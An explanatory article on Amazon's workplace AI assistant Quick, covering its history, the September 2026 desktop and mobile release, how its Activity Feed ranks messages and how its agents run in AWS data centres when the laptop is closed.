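# Amazon Quick on desktop and mobile: the September 2026 release of Amazon's AI assistant for work

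## What is Amazon Quick, and where did it come from?

Amazon Quick is an AI assistant for office work. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells it to companies and offers a free version to individuals. Users connect Quick to their work accounts and data, such as email, a calendar, Slack or Microsoft Teams, files and the company's sales records, then type requests in ordinary language. Quick answers using those sources and the public internet. AWS says it can also schedule meetings, send emails and create dashboards for the user. For larger requests, it can produce a research report with citations, a slide presentation, or a small web application that uses live company data.

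A sales representative preparing to meet a customer may need the latest emails, the attendee list from the calendar invitation, a colleague's remarks in Slack, the customer's purchase history and a half-finished presentation on a laptop. Preparing by hand means opening each program, searching it and copying the useful parts into one document. With Quick, the representative asks for a briefing, and the software searches these sources and writes a page. According to Amazon (2026), Quick can also act without being asked, bringing up the relevant Slack threads, the document the user edited the day before and any briefing notes ahead of a 2 p.m. meeting. If nobody has updated the record of a deal since March, the briefing will describe the deal as it stood then.

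### Agents, connectors and permissions

Much of Quick consists of agents, which are AI programs that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps instead of only answering questions. A language model receives the request along with a list of tools, such as one that searches a mailbox and one that creates a calendar event. It picks a tool, reads the result, picks the next, and stops when the task looks complete. In one of Amazon's examples, a representative who has just closed a deal asks Quick to draft a note announcing it. Quick looks up the usual recipients in its stored record of the user's work, takes the details from a message the representative sent the week before, and creates action items for the team. It also suggests copying in the communications department, because the representative had remarked in Slack that this customer could make a good reference. A search box would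 not have made that suggestion, and a careful user would want to review it before the email goes out.

Each step depends on a connector, a link that lets Quick read from, and often write to, another application. A connector to Outlook fetches messages, and one to Salesforce fetches entries from customer relationship management (CRM) software, the shared database where a company records its customers, contacts and the status of each pending sale. In an AWS example reported by Millward (2026) in *AWS Expands Amazon Quick With AI-Native Apps, Industry Tools*, a sales team records a new deal in the CRM software, and Quick proposes the matching change to the finance department's spreadsheet, with a pointer to the source.

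Before a connector can fetch anything, someone has to grant it permission. The usual method across the industry is OAuth, an open standard for delegated access. To link a Gmail account to an assistant, for example, a user clicks a button and signs in on Google's own page, so the assistant never receives the password. Google then lists what the assistant would be allowed to do, such as read or send messages. If the user agrees, Google issues a token, a string of characters that works as a limited key, and the assistant presents it with every later request. The user or the company's administrator can cancel the token without changing the password. Until one of them does, the assistant can generally keep using or renewing it while the user is away, which allows software to work on someone's email overnight.

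The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic first published in November 2024, lets AI assistants connect to outside tools and data. It is meant to reduce the slow work of writing a separate connector for every application. The maker of an application runs an MCP server, a program that gives any compatible assistant a list of the available operations and the information each one requires. The assistant's model reads those descriptions and can then call the operations. ETCentric reported in *AWS Quick Suite a One-Window AI Integration and Agent Tool* that Quick could connect to more than 1,000 outside business applications through MCP.

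### From dashboards to an assistant

Quick descends from two older AWS products, one for numbers and one for documents. The older, QuickSight, is a business intelligence service, which turns company data into charts and dashboards. Amazon introduced it in October 2015 and made it generally available on 15 November 2016. General availability means that a vendor offers a product as finished and supported. It normally follows a preview, during which customers can use the product while its features and terms may still change. AWS announced in *Amazon QuickSight Now Generally Available* (2016) that customers could upload Excel files or connect databases and Salesforce, and said the service cost a tenth as much as traditional tools.

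The speed came from an engine named SPICE, which All Things Distributed described in *Expanding the Cloud* (2015). SPICE compresses a copy of the customer's data and holds it in memory by column instead of by row. To chart total sales by region, the engine can then read only the sales and region columns. QuickSight users built charts by choosing fields, rather than through conversation.

QuickSight also gave Amazon a start on phones, with an iPhone app that dates from about 2016. *Installing QuickSight Application* (Nadipalli, 2017) explained how to download it in January 2017, and SplitMetrics' 2024 record of the app's listing, *Amazon QuickSight*, includes a user review marked as eight years old. On 7 November 2019, AWS announced a new Android app and a major update to the iPhone app in *Amazon QuickSight goes Mobile, launches Cross Source Join and More* (2019).

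That iPhone app is today's Quick app under an earlier name. Apple gives every app in its store a number that stays the same when the app is renamed. A 2017 guide from the publisher Packt links to the QuickSight app as number 1148226615. In January 2026 the same number led to the App Store's *Amazon Quick Suite* page. Its description listed a chat assistant first, followed by three functions for looking at dashboards and data. The September 2026 release therefore gave a new use to an app that Amazon's customers had had on their phones for most of a decade.

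The second ancestor is Amazon Q Business, a workplace chatbot that answered employees' questions using their company's own documents, stored in systems such as SharePoint, Confluence and ServiceNow. It was part of the Amazon Q family of products, which AWS unveiled at re:Invent, its annual conference, and made generally available in 2024. Constellation Research's *Amazon Q generally available with new pricing plans* reports that Q Business could connect to more than 40 business tools. By December 2024 it had extensions for the Chrome, Edge and Firefox browsers and worked inside Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to AWS News Feed's *Enhance your productivity with new extensions and integrations in Amazon Q Business* (2024).

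AWS had been combining the two lines for some time. According to the data-catalogue company Atlan, AWS previewed a feature called QuickSight Q in 2020 and released it in 2021, then followed it with Amazon Q in QuickSight, which became generally available in 2024. The more expensive of the two Q Business plans already included QuickSight, so customers could buy the dashboards and the chatbot together well before AWS made them one product.

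AWS completed the merger on 9 October 2025, when *Introducing Amazon Quick Suite* (2025) announced the general availability of what it called "agentic teammates". Constellation Research's *AWS launches Amazon Quick Suite, aims to automate business workflows* describes the suite as combining features of Q Business and QuickSight with new research and automation capabilities. The research agent plans an investigation, gathers evidence from company data and the web, and writes a report with its sources attached. The suite had two automation tools. Quick Flows lets an employee set up a repeatable job, such as a weekly report, by describing it in plain language. Quick Automate handles longer processes that run across several systems, such as keeping Salesforce and a data warehouse in sync.

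AWS respelled QuickSight as Quick Sight and made it a component of the new product, and existing QuickSight customers moved to Quick Suite, as CIO Dive reported. A list of Quick's corporate customers may therefore include firms that originally bought a dashboard service and were not looking for an assistant. According to Atlan, AWS closed Q Business to new customers on 31 July 2026 and directs them to Quick instead.

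### The desktop preview of April 2026

People still mainly used Quick Suite in a browser, through an account their employer had arranged. AWS changed both on 28 April 2026, at an event that included its chief executive, Matt Garman. Its round-up of that day's announcements lists the new desktop app for Windows and macOS as a preview (AWS, 2026). Every Quick subscriber could try the app, but only in the AWS region in Northern Virginia, according to AWS News Feed (2026). The app could send system notifications about action items and calendar clashes, operate web pages and desktop programs, and connect to MCP servers on the user's computer. Amazon also added connections to Google Workspace, Zoom, Airtable, Dropbox and Microsoft Teams, and previewed extensions that put Quick inside Outlook, Word, PowerPoint and Excel.

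AWS also introduced two new plans that day, Free and Plus. Until then, new users had signed up through AWS itself. The App Store listing of January 2026 sent them to the AWS console, the control panel technical staff use to manage servers and storage. Under the new plans, AWS announced in *Start using Amazon Quick for free in minutes* (2026), anyone could sign up without an AWS account, using a personal email address or an existing Google, Apple, GitHub or Amazon login. The desktop app stayed in preview for a little over four months, until AWS announced its general release on 9 September in *Amazon Quick desktop app is now generally available on macOS and Windows* (2026).

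### Why Amazon wanted a program on the desktop

Amazon's stated reason was that the material an assistant needs is scattered across dozens of applications, and some of it is stored on the user's laptop. A website cannot browse a computer's folders, so the user has to upload each file, and upload it again when it changes. With permission, a desktop program can read the folder directly and keep up with the changes. It can also run other software on the machine. In Amazon's example, a single request has Quick pull figures from an internal web tool, analyse them with a Python script on the user's computer, and paste the results into a document. For older company systems that have no connector, the app can operate the browser much as a person would.

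SiliconANGLE's report on the launch, *Amazon revamps Quick as a proactive desktop app that gets work done* (2026), says the main problem Amazon wanted to solve was that existing AI tools leave people pasting text back and forth and switching between windows. A program that stays open in the background also has an advantage over a browser tab because it can watch for new messages and alert the user without waiting for a question.

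AWS emphasises that the Free and Plus plans require no credit card and no help from an IT department. An employee can try Quick without a purchasing decision, and may be able to link a work mailbox too, unless the employer restricts such connections. Open sign-up widened the market well beyond companies that already rent servers from Amazon. AWS could have opened sign-up for the browser version alone, but a desktop app that anyone can download is of little use if only corporate AWS customers can log in.

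Amazon has a commercial interest in its assistant gathering context about users, though its launch material mentions this only as a benefit to the user. At the AWS Summit in 2026, Swami Sivasubramanian, the company's vice president for agentic AI, argued that more interactions give the assistant more context, which improves its results and leads people to hand over more of their work. Constellation Research's *AWS really wants you to try Amazon Quick, eyes enterprise adoption* quotes him calling this momentum one of a customer's most valuable assets. If he is right, an assistant becomes harder to leave the longer someone uses it, and a desktop program that runs all day gathers context faster than a website the same person visits twice a week.

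Amazon also presented Quick as a way out of rivals' "walled gardens", meaning assistants that work well only with their own maker's software. Working across other companies' programs was a natural position in April, when Quick included no rival to Word or Google Docs. By 30 November, Amazon was building one. *AWS Quick’s new AI-native productivity tools transform how work gets done* (Thakkar, 2026) introduced Quick Docs, Quick Sheets and Quick Slides, in which people and agents edit the same file. Quick still connects to Microsoft's and Google's programs, but Amazon now competes with some of them.

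### Three names in fourteen months

The product has had three names since October 2025. AWS still called it "Amazon Quick Suite" on 16 December 2025, when it announced a browser extension update in *Amazon Quick Suite browser extension now supports Quick Flows* (2025). AWS had dropped "Suite" by the time it launched the desktop preview on 28 April 2026.

Amazon changed the name "Amazon Quick" to "AWS Quick" in November 2026. It applied for the US trademark on 5 November, and Nebula's *Amazon filed the trademark “AWS QUICK”*, a tracker that copies official filings, records that the company had not yet begun to use the name commercially. The new name was public by 22 November, since AiSeek's *AWS Quick adds a browser workspace, updated extension and Microsoft 365 add-ins* (2026) treats the change as already made.

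AiSeek, citing the trade magazine Adweek, links the new name to the product's first advertising campaign, which presented Quick as software for the workplace rather than an agent for both work and private life. This account is second-hand, but it fits AWS's current product page, which calls Quick "the AI workspace built only for work". Most people who recognise the name AWS associate it with business computing, whereas "Amazon" also brings to mind parcels and television.

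Sivasubramanian was still using the old name, "Amazon Quick", in a briefing to journalists on 26 November, which Kelly (2026) quotes in *AWS Quick*, and Millward used both the old and new names in an article on 4 December. All three sources refer to the same product, as does much of what AWS published about Quick Suite in 2025. However, anything written before April 2026 describes Quick without its desktop app.

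## What did Amazon release in September 2026?

On 9 September 2026, the desktop app left preview and became generally available on Windows and macOS. The same day, Amazon added the Activity Feed, which the desktop app already had, to Quick's iPhone and Android apps. The feed is a single list of items from a user's email, messages, calendar and business software, with the most important at the top. Amazon also linked the computer and phone apps, so a user can start a chat or task on one and continue it on the other.

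Some press coverage conflated these changes. Quick had been generally available since October 2025, and people could already use it in a browser on macOS and Windows. Only the desktop app had still been in preview. Dotson (2026), in *Amazon makes its agentic AI platform Quick generally available for desktop*, instead reported that Quick itself was now generally available on both systems. GeekWire reported the announcements separately and described the feed as an addition to existing mobile apps.

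### The desktop app

General availability changed the app's status more than its contents. The status matters because many companies will not put preview software on thousands of laptops. AWS now promises "production-grade stability" and applies its service-level commitments, which are a vendor's pledges about how reliably a service will run, to the app. The September notice gives no reliability figure for it.

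Sivasubramanian told GeekWire in June that a team of about six engineers had started work on the app in late January and shipped the preview on 28 April. The app therefore reached general release less than eight months after work began.

According to AWS's *Understanding the desktop interface*, the app opens on a home screen with a box for requests and a summary of the most urgent items in the feed. A column on the left links to chats, the full feed, a library of saved work, and shared collections of material called spaces. Users can choose a fast, balanced or "smart" response before sending a request. They can also open an incognito chat, which Quick leaves out of the saved history.

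### The feed on the phone

Amazon had redesigned the activity feed at least once by September. AWS's *Amazon Quick announces autonomous agents, multi-dataset analytics, and redesigned activity feed* (2026), published on 17 June, announced a version that let users rate items with a thumbs up or down, reply to emails and Slack messages, and approve requests without leaving Quick.

AWS brought this list to phones on 9 September (*Amazon Quick activity feed now available on iOS and Android mobile devices*, 2026). Users can act on items from the phone and have Quick add its own items on a schedule. In AWS's example, a user asks to see the day's customer meetings at 7:30 every morning, with three bullet points to prepare for them. The mobile app costs nothing extra for anyone who already has access to Quick.

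The phone app was also older than some reports suggested. Constellation Research wrote in June that AWS had "launched a mobile app" at its New York summit, but the iPhone app dates back to the QuickSight dashboards of about 2016. AWS may have relaunched the old app that summer, which could explain the report. In the Android version history in APKMirror's *What's new in Amazon Quick 4.39.13* (2026), the copies from April and May 2026 have version numbers beginning with 3, and the next copy, from 24 August, is 4.18.1. Software makers usually reserve a new first digit for a major overhaul. APKMirror does not hold every version, so its list cannot date the change more closely.

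### Moving between devices

Some synchronisation existed from the start of the preview. AWS's *Amazon Quick now available as a desktop application for macOS and Windows* (2026) announced in April that the desktop and browser versions shared the same agents, memory and knowledge graph, which is Quick's stored record of the people, projects and events in a user's work and how they are related. The September release extended synchronisation to the phone, and the items that now sync between the mobile and desktop apps include chats and folders (Amazon, 2026).

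AWS suggests starting an agent before leaving the office, giving it further instructions from a phone on the way home, and reading the result on arrival. The agent has to keep running after the laptop is closed, so in the same release AWS began running scheduled agents in its own data centres. These agents work at set times or watch for events without the user present.

In June, AWS said Quick's agents "operate continuously", which made it sound as if they could already run with the laptop closed. But AWS's *Amazon Quick adds always-on agents, a sharper feed, and enterprise controls* (2026) announced in September that agents "no longer stop when you step away", which implies that closing the laptop had stopped at least some of them until then. According to AWS's *Mission Control*, an agent that needs a file or program on the laptop still needs the laptop to be on and the app to be running.

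### The smaller additions

AWS announced the day's other changes in one short notice. Users can now send files to colleagues through Quick and publish agents and skills for others in the organisation to find and install. A skill is a reusable set of instructions for a particular kind of job, such as formatting a quarterly report. AWS also opened a catalogue of official skills, so new users can start without writing their own.

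The desktop app now includes spaces, which are shared collections that a team can ask questions about, and the small applications that users build by describing them to Quick. Users can also turn a folder on their laptop into a space that is searchable once Quick has indexed it. Someone with several hundred contracts in a folder could then ask which expire this year instead of opening each one.

Amazon added inline citations to Quick's answers, placing references next to the statements they support. AWS presents them as a way to "verify every answer against its source". They make checking quicker, but the user still has to open each source to see whether it supports the statement.

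AWS added filters to the feed, a better view for catching up after an absence, a daily briefing that refreshes three times a day, and a search that goes back up to seven days. For administrators, it added support for mobile device management, custom permissions for individual users, and a connection to Microsoft Purview's data loss prevention tools. AWS also raised subscribers' monthly allowance of agent hours, the unit it uses to meter Quick's working time.

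Amazon released the tool for building applications separately, taking it out of preview on 1 September. AWS's *Amazon Quick now lets you build custom apps with natural language* (2026) lists it as available only on the Plus, Professional and Enterprise plans. The insurer New York Life had used the preview to build a training portal for one of its divisions.

### A sales representative's day

AWS's *Amazon Quick is now generally available on desktop* shows how the parts fit together by following a sales representative at a manufacturing company who has an important customer meeting coming up. She starts on her laptop by typing a single request for a briefing. Quick selects which emails, files and records to include and writes the document in the background.

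In the morning she goes through her feed on her phone. Without opening another app, she approves an addition to the briefing and responds to a request related to her vice president's pipeline review, which covers sales still in progress. She decides whether the new material belongs in the briefing and what to tell her vice president.

Back at the laptop, the representative opens Mission Control, the screen where Quick lists what each agent has done, is doing or needs from the user. AWS says users can open a finished job to see the agent's steps, pause or cancel a job in progress, and answer a waiting agent. She reviews the completed briefing, then shares it with her account team. The review is her best chance to catch a mistake, since she has a full-sized screen and her colleagues have not yet read the document.

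After the meeting, she returns to her phone and has Quick refine and send a follow-up message to the customer, then prepare the next morning's materials for the engineering department. She decides to contact the customer, but AWS does not mention her reading the final wording before Quick sends it. An error in the message would reach someone outside the company.

AWS's conclusion that "every decision stays yours while Quick handles the rest" is a fair description of the approvals, but Quick also makes many choices before the representative sees anything, including which of the customer's emails matter and which figures to leave out. She can correct those choices only if she notices them. The number of decisions that reach her also depends on her settings, which can range from approving each step to giving an agent a broad goal and leaving it to work.

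The preview could already handle the first part of this day. The morning on the phone needs the new mobile feed, and the return to the laptop needs the two apps to share the same work. If the representative puts both devices away for the night, the engineering materials will be ready by morning only because the agent can run elsewhere.

### Who could use it

AWS requires macOS 13 or later on a Mac with an Apple processor, which Apple began using in late 2020. The app does not run on Intel Macs. The user guide lists the minimum as macOS 12, so anyone on that version would be wise to update before relying on the app. PCs need Windows 10 version 1903, released in May 2019, or later, according to the download page.

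According to the guide, both systems need 8 GB of memory and 2 GB of disk space for installation, and AWS recommends 10 GB or more for the search index and knowledge graph. The Windows version needs an x86-64 processor, the standard type made by Intel and AMD.

Every user needs an internet connection, even to ask about a file saved on their own laptop. The app can read the file directly, but the language model that interprets it runs in AWS's data centres.

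Individuals can sign in straight away. On first use, the app offers to connect an email account and calendar, a messaging service, and folders on the computer. The user can skip any of them.

Employees with a company account needed an administrator to turn on desktop access. In September, the administrator had to register the app with the company's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins. AWS removed that requirement on 2 November, according to *Amazon Quicksight Updates & Release Notes* (2026) from Releasebot, a site that collects product announcements. An administrator now adds a single connector, after which anyone who can sign in to Quick on the web can use the same login on the desktop.

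### What changed for people who had the preview

People who installed the preview in April could already use it to access local files, receive alerts and control other programs. In June, AWS (2026) added tools to create and run multi-step agents in the desktop app. For these early users, the most noticeable change in September was probably being able to close the laptop and follow an agent's progress from a phone. The local-folder spaces and inline citations were useful additions to what the app could already do.

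The rules on plans changed too. During the preview, the app was limited to Plus and Enterprise accounts, though Free accounts could try it for their first 30 days, according to *Amazon Quick on desktop*, a page in AWS's user guide. A later version of the page omits the 30-day limit and refers readers to the pricing page for the plans that include the app.

For companies, location could matter more than features. AWS divides its data centres into regions, and a company's Quick account stores its data in one of them. According to the April notice, the preview was available only in Northern Virginia, although the user guide later listed it for Enterprise accounts in every region that supported Quick. The general release covered seven regions: Northern Virginia, Oregon, Ireland, London, Frankfurt, Tokyo and Sydney. Singapore was added on 11 November, according to Releasebot. AWS also sells the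 older dashboard service in places such as Seoul and central Canada, but lists no agentic features for Quick accounts there.

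## How does the Activity Feed decide what to show?

An AI agent inside Quick sorts the Activity Feed. It reads new emails, chat messages and calendar changes from the user's connected accounts, labels each one by importance, and writes a short summary.

### One email's path through the feed

Suppose a customer emails a sales representative at 10:40 a.m. and asks for a revised quote by 4 p.m. Quick can read the email because the representative has set up the Outlook connector. She can also choose which connected services supply items to the feed, so she could leave out Slack if she finds it too noisy.

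The built-in feed agent finds the email at its next check, and users can set how often it checks. If it checks every 30 minutes, a message that arrives just after one check takes nearly half an hour to reach the feed. Someone who has to answer customers within minutes would still need Outlook's own notifications.

The agent then gives the email one of three levels. AWS defined them in the June 2026 version of its guide to the desktop app:

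| Level | Meaning | AWS's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Important | Needs the user's immediate attention | Direct mentions, urgent requests, time-sensitive updates |
| Informational | Relevant to the user's work, but needs no immediate action | Project updates, team announcements |
| Low priority | Nice to know, and can wait | General channel activity, messages sent for information only |

The quote request should be labeled Important, because the customer wants an answer the same day. But the definitions depend more on urgency than on consequences. A contract that the representative must read closely by the end of the month could matter more than the quote, but it fits the Informational level because it needs no immediate action. A Slack message that thanks her by name requires nothing from her, but it is a direct mention, which is AWS's first example of an Important item. To label such messages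 sensibly, the agent has to work out what the sender wants from her, not just look for her name or the word "urgent".

These definitions may have changed since June. In the November version of the same page, AWS no longer lists the levels and refers readers to a separate page about the feed. By then, AWS had also added the user's calendar and to-do list to the feed.

Once the email has a level, it appears in the feed as a card. The card shows which service the item came from, a summary, a coloured importance label, and buttons for actions Quick can carry out. If the message needs a reply, Quick adds a draft. Besides replying and approving, the user can forward or delegate a message from the feed, according to *Get back hours every day with autonomous agents in Amazon Quick*, an AWS blog post from June reposted by HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college.

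For the quote request, the summary might read "Customer wants a revised quote by 4 p.m." The representative would then know what to do next, but she might lack details she needs to do it well. If the customer says in the last line that the price must include delivery and the summary omits this, she will find out only by opening the original email. The draft reply may omit it too.

### The feed agent's settings

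The feed agent is one of Quick's routines, which are jobs that run on a schedule. AWS supplies it ready-made, but users can change how often it runs, which tools it can use, its written instructions and the model it runs on. A routine's settings also let users make the model reason longer before it responds, or give it tools that search the user's profile.

The feed agent has instructions that the user can edit and a choice of language model, so a language model probably reads each message and picks the label. Older systems for ranking email typically have no such instructions. They calculate a score from measurements, such as how often the user replies to a particular sender. Gmail's Priority Inbox, which Google introduced in 2010, worked broadly in this way. Neither the guide nor AWS's June and September announcements explains how Quick combines the model's reading of a message with what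 it has learned about the user, or how it orders two items with the same label.

Written instructions are most useful when the user's past behaviour is a poor guide. A representative who took over a hospital's account yesterday has never replied to anyone there, so her history gives Quick no reason to treat the hospital's emails as important. She could add an instruction to mark them all Important until the contract is signed, and the agent can follow it from its next run.

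### Summaries, filters and search

Quick can combine related messages. In AWS's example, six messages about a problem that staff have escalated to someone more senior become one card with drafted replies (HKU SPACE). This helps most when the messages repeat each other. If five people ask for news and a sixth reports that the customer has cancelled, a good summary has to lead with the cancellation.

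Catch-up mode gives a single summary of everything that happened while someone was away, grouped by importance. A manager who has spent four hours in meetings would see urgent requests first, then project updates, then general chatter. The grouping relies on the original labels, so an urgent request that the agent marked as Low priority will be near the bottom of the summary too.

The daily briefing is for people who have not been away. It refreshes three times a day, but AWS did not say in September at what times. The briefing cannot include messages that arrive after its latest refresh, so the feed remains the better place to look for recent news. The home screen's summary of urgent items, called Quick Briefs by November, links to the full feed.

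The new filters at the top of the feed narrow the list. The feed's search goes back only seven days, so someone who returns from a two-week holiday and wants a message from the first week will have to look in the original mailbox or chat program, or ask Quick to search there.

### Items that users request

Most feed items start with something another person did, such as sending an email or moving a meeting. Routines that users set up can also post items, such as the 7:30 a.m. list of customer meetings. AWS says these routines can draw on any connected data source.

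To produce that list, the agent has to read the day's calendar and work out which meetings involve customers. An entry named "Catch-up with Priya" belongs on the list only if Priya works for a customer, which the agent might learn from her email address or the CRM records. It then finds material about each customer and reduces it to three points. The user has set the time and the length, but the agent chooses which facts to include. If Priya's company complained last week, the complaint should probably be one of the three points.

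AWS lists several other uses for routines, such as summarising unread messages, new email and the day's calendar each morning, checking a project's chat channel daily, and searching the web each week for news about named companies. Users can create a routine by describing it in chat, and can send the result to another connected application instead of the feed.

AWS also suggests an inbox routine that scans new email every 30 minutes and flags anything urgent, which is much the same job the feed agent already does. If a user turns on both, two agents will read the same mailbox under different instructions and may flag different emails as urgent. Every routine that posts to the feed also adds to the list that the feed is meant to shorten, so ten daily routines would add 50 items over a five-day week.

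### How Quick learns what matters to a user

The simplest way to correct the feed is to give an item a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Quick also learns from the user's ordinary behaviour. According to AWS's June post, it learns which messages the user always answers quickly, which threads they skip, and which topics take up their week (HKU SPACE). In September, AWS described this more generally as learning the user's "relationships, priorities, and patterns". Dotson adds that current activity counts too, so a project the user is emailing about or discussing with Quick rises in the feed.

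Behaviour is easy to collect but can mislead. People often answer simple messages at once and put off difficult ones. A representative might accept a lunch invitation within a minute and take two days to answer a complaint from her largest customer. If Quick treated reply speed as a direct measure of importance, it would rank the lunch above the complaint. Skipped threads are ambiguous too, since she may have ignored one because it was irrelevant, a colleague was dealing with it, or she was on a plane.

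A thumbs down is also ambiguous. If the representative gives one to a newsletter from the finance department, she may want fewer newsletters, fewer messages from finance, or just no more issues of that newsletter. If Quick applied her rating to the whole department, it could rank next month's request for missing receipts lower. AWS's announcements do not explain how widely a rating applies or how many ratings it takes to change the order.

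Ratings are also better at correcting trivial messages ranked too high than urgent ones ranked too low, because a user may never see a message at the bottom of the feed and so cannot rate it. Over several weeks, Quick could receive dozens of complaints about unnecessary items and almost none about missed ones, which would push it towards showing less. A user can offset this by occasionally reading the Low priority items and giving a thumbs up to any that deserved more attention.

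AWS's *What is Amazon Quick on desktop?* describes a page named My context, where users can review and manage the knowledge graph and Quick's long-term memory of their preferences and ways of working. If Quick still lists a finished project as current, for example, the user can correct that there. These records could help explain an odd ranking, but AWS does not describe the page as giving the reason for each label.

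### Items that disappear

Dotson reports that low-priority notifications stay in a separate space, where users can find them and bring them back if they become relevant.

AWS says that items Quick's agents have dealt with disappear from the feed, leaving "a short queue of things only you can act on." An agent that processes purchase orders might complete a routine order and remove it from the list. This keeps the feed short, but the user loses the most obvious prompt to check the agent's work. AWS's launch post does not mention a list of resolved items.

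Mission Control partly answers this, because a user can open a finished run there and ask the agent follow-up questions about it. But AWS organises the record by agent and run, not by message, so someone who wants to know what happened to a particular customer's email must first work out which agent handled it. The search AWS added in September may help, although the announcement does not specify whether it finds resolved items. The email itself should still be in the mailbox unless an agent has moved or deleted it.

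Mission Control also counts failed runs, but this figure is a poor measure of how well the agent sorts items. AWS defines a failed run as one that ended with an error. If the feed agent reads 40 emails, marks the most urgent one as Low priority and finishes normally, the run does not count as a failure.

### Measuring the feed's mistakes

AWS gives no error rates for the feed in its guide to the interface or in the June and September announcements. To see which figures would be useful, suppose 200 items reach a user in one day and 10 need a reply. The feed marks 14 as Important, and 9 of those do need a reply. For simplicity, this example treats "Important" as meaning "needs a reply", although some urgent updates don't need one.

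| | Needs a reply | Needs no reply |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Important | 9 | 5 |
| Not marked Important | 1 | 185 |

Precision is the share of marked items that needed a reply, which here is 9 out of 14, or 64%. Recall is the share of items needing a reply that the feed marked, which here is 9 out of 10, or 90%. The feed raised five false alarms and missed one message.

A vendor could also truthfully describe this feed as 97% accurate, because it labelled 194 of the 200 items correctly. That figure would be almost useless, because a feed that marked nothing as Important would still be right about the 190 items that need no reply. Its accuracy would be 95% and its recall would be zero.

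The single missed message may matter more than all five false alarms. If the user takes 20 seconds to read and dismiss each false alarm, all five take less than two minutes. The missed message could be the customer's request for a quote by 4 p.m., and if the representative doesn't find it until the next morning, the customer may have bought from someone else. It could also be a reminder about a form due next week, in which case missing it would do no harm. Either miss lowers recall by the same amount, so a company testing the feed should look at which messages it missed as well as how many.

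Vendors can usually reduce missed messages by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. A more cautious version of the feed might mark 30 items as Important and catch all 10 that need a reply. Recall would rise to 100%, but precision would fall to 33%, since 20 of the 30 would be false alarms. The user would spend another five minutes a day dismissing the 15 extra items. That is worthwhile if a missed message loses the user more than five minutes on average, as long as they keep reading the list with the same care. Someone who learns that two out of three "Important" items are trivial may start to skim them and miss a message that the feed had marked correctly.

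Users can measure the feed's recall, the share of messages needing a reply that it finds, by going through their original mailbox and chat programs at the end of the day and counting those messages. The feed alone is not enough because it no longer shows resolved items. One day is also too short. If the feed finds 9 out of 10 messages, a 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 60% to 98%. If it finds 45 out of 50 over a working week, the interval narrows to roughly 79% to 96%. A team could split the work among several people before relying on the feed.

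### From sorting messages to interrupting people

On 30 November, AWS announced a preview in which Quick looks for changes that affect the user's work, including those in meetings and conversations the user wasn't part of. It searches email, chat, documents, dashboards and news, then prepares a follow-up without being asked. In an example reprinted by Releasebot, a company posts new prices and Quick revises a proposal that the user had promised to colleagues. In a similar example from Thakkar, company leaders approve new discount rates during a meeting and Quick suggests a change to the finance department's forecast.

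Quick also judges how urgent each change is. It can send a phone notification if the news cannot wait, or leave the item in the feed if it can. An unnecessary notification can interrupt a customer meeting or a family dinner, which is more disruptive than spending a few seconds on an unnecessary item when the user chooses to check the feed. A sensible system would therefore require stronger evidence of urgency to send a notification than to mark an item as Important.

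The preview can also go wrong in more ways than the original feed. To label an email, Quick has to interpret one message and assess its importance to one person. To revise the proposal, it must detect the new prices, connect them to a promise the user made earlier, confirm that they apply to this customer and change the correct figures. AWS says Quick shows its sources and sends nothing without the user's approval, which gives the user a final chance to catch mistakes. At launch, the preview was open only to companies whose administrators had requested access.

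## How do agents keep working when the laptop is closed, and where is the data kept?

Quick's agents keep working because they run in AWS's data centres. The laptop supplies some of their tools, such as access to the folders on its disk, and those tools stop working when the user closes the lid. Most of the data is in the cloud too. AWS now keeps conversations, memory and the knowledge graph in the customer's Quick account. During the preview, according to AWS's guide, they were stored on the user's computer, and Amazon advertised this as a reason to trust the product.

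### The app, the agent runtime and the model

Amazon Quick divides its work between the desktop app and a cloud environment called the agent runtime, according to AWS's guide for administrators as of 23 November. The app shows the conversation and operates tools on the user's computer. In the agent runtime, a language model processes requests and calls tools. The runtime runs on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for hosting agents. The model runs on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for language models from Amazon and other companies.

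AWS gives each user a separate runtime, and AgentCore runs each session in its own microVM, a small virtual computer isolated from the others on the same hardware. If one employee's agent loads a confidential contract, someone else's agent should not be able to read it from memory.

AWS does not name the language models behind the Fast, Balanced and Smart settings, and it can change them. In May, AWS's *Skills and agents* named Amazon Nova Canvas, but that model generates images. So a company that wants to know how often Quick misreads a contract can't look up test results for the underlying model and has to test Quick directly.

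Quick also uses embedding models, which turn passages of text into lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. A search for "late delivery" can then find an email about a shipment that "still hasn't arrived". AWS hosts these models on Amazon SageMaker AI, another of its services.

### One chat request in five steps

Suppose a sales representative asks Quick which delivery date a hospital agreed to. AWS's guide breaks a chat request into five steps, which in this case would go as follows:

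1. The desktop app sends the question to Quick, along with any attachments and a token that proves who the representative is.
2. The agent runtime passes the question to the model, which decides to search her Outlook mailbox.
3. Quick checks the search against the permissions that the administrator, the connector's owner and the representative have set. If they all allow it, the search goes ahead.
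4. The runtime saves the conversation in encrypted form, including the question, the answer, the tool calls and the citations.
5. Quick sends the answer back to the app.

For a harder question, the runtime would repeat the second and third steps several times. In this example, the representative uses the laptop only at the beginning and the end. If she closes it right after sending the question, the runtime can still search the mailbox and save the answer, and she can read it later on her phone.

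If the hospital's answer is in a spreadsheet on the laptop's disk, the runtime has to send the desktop app a request to open the file. The request travels over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and carries messages in both directions. The app opens this connection from the laptop, so a company doesn't have to allow incoming connections through its firewall. When the laptop goes to sleep, the connection drops, and the runtime has no other way to reach the disk.

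### Which tools need the laptop

A tool keeps working when the laptop is closed if it runs in AWS's data centres. The table combines the November guide with AWS's *Connectors* page of the same date.

| Tool | Where it runs | With the laptop closed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud connectors, such as Outlook, Slack, Jira and Salesforce | AWS | Works |
| Web search and reading web pages | AWS | Works |
| Remote browser, in preview | AWS | Works |
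| Files in folders on the laptop | Laptop | Stops |
| The user's own browser | Laptop | Stops |
| MCP servers added in the desktop app | Laptop | Stops |
| Coding agents, such as Claude Code | Laptop | Stops |
| Running program code | AWS or laptop | Depends where it runs |

The entry for program code reflects either a recent change or an inconsistency between AWS's pages. On 18 October, AWS's *Troubleshooting* still listed code execution among the tools that need the computer, while the November guide describes code as running in either place. An agent may therefore be able to calculate monthly totals overnight with the laptop closed, but users should test this before relying on it.

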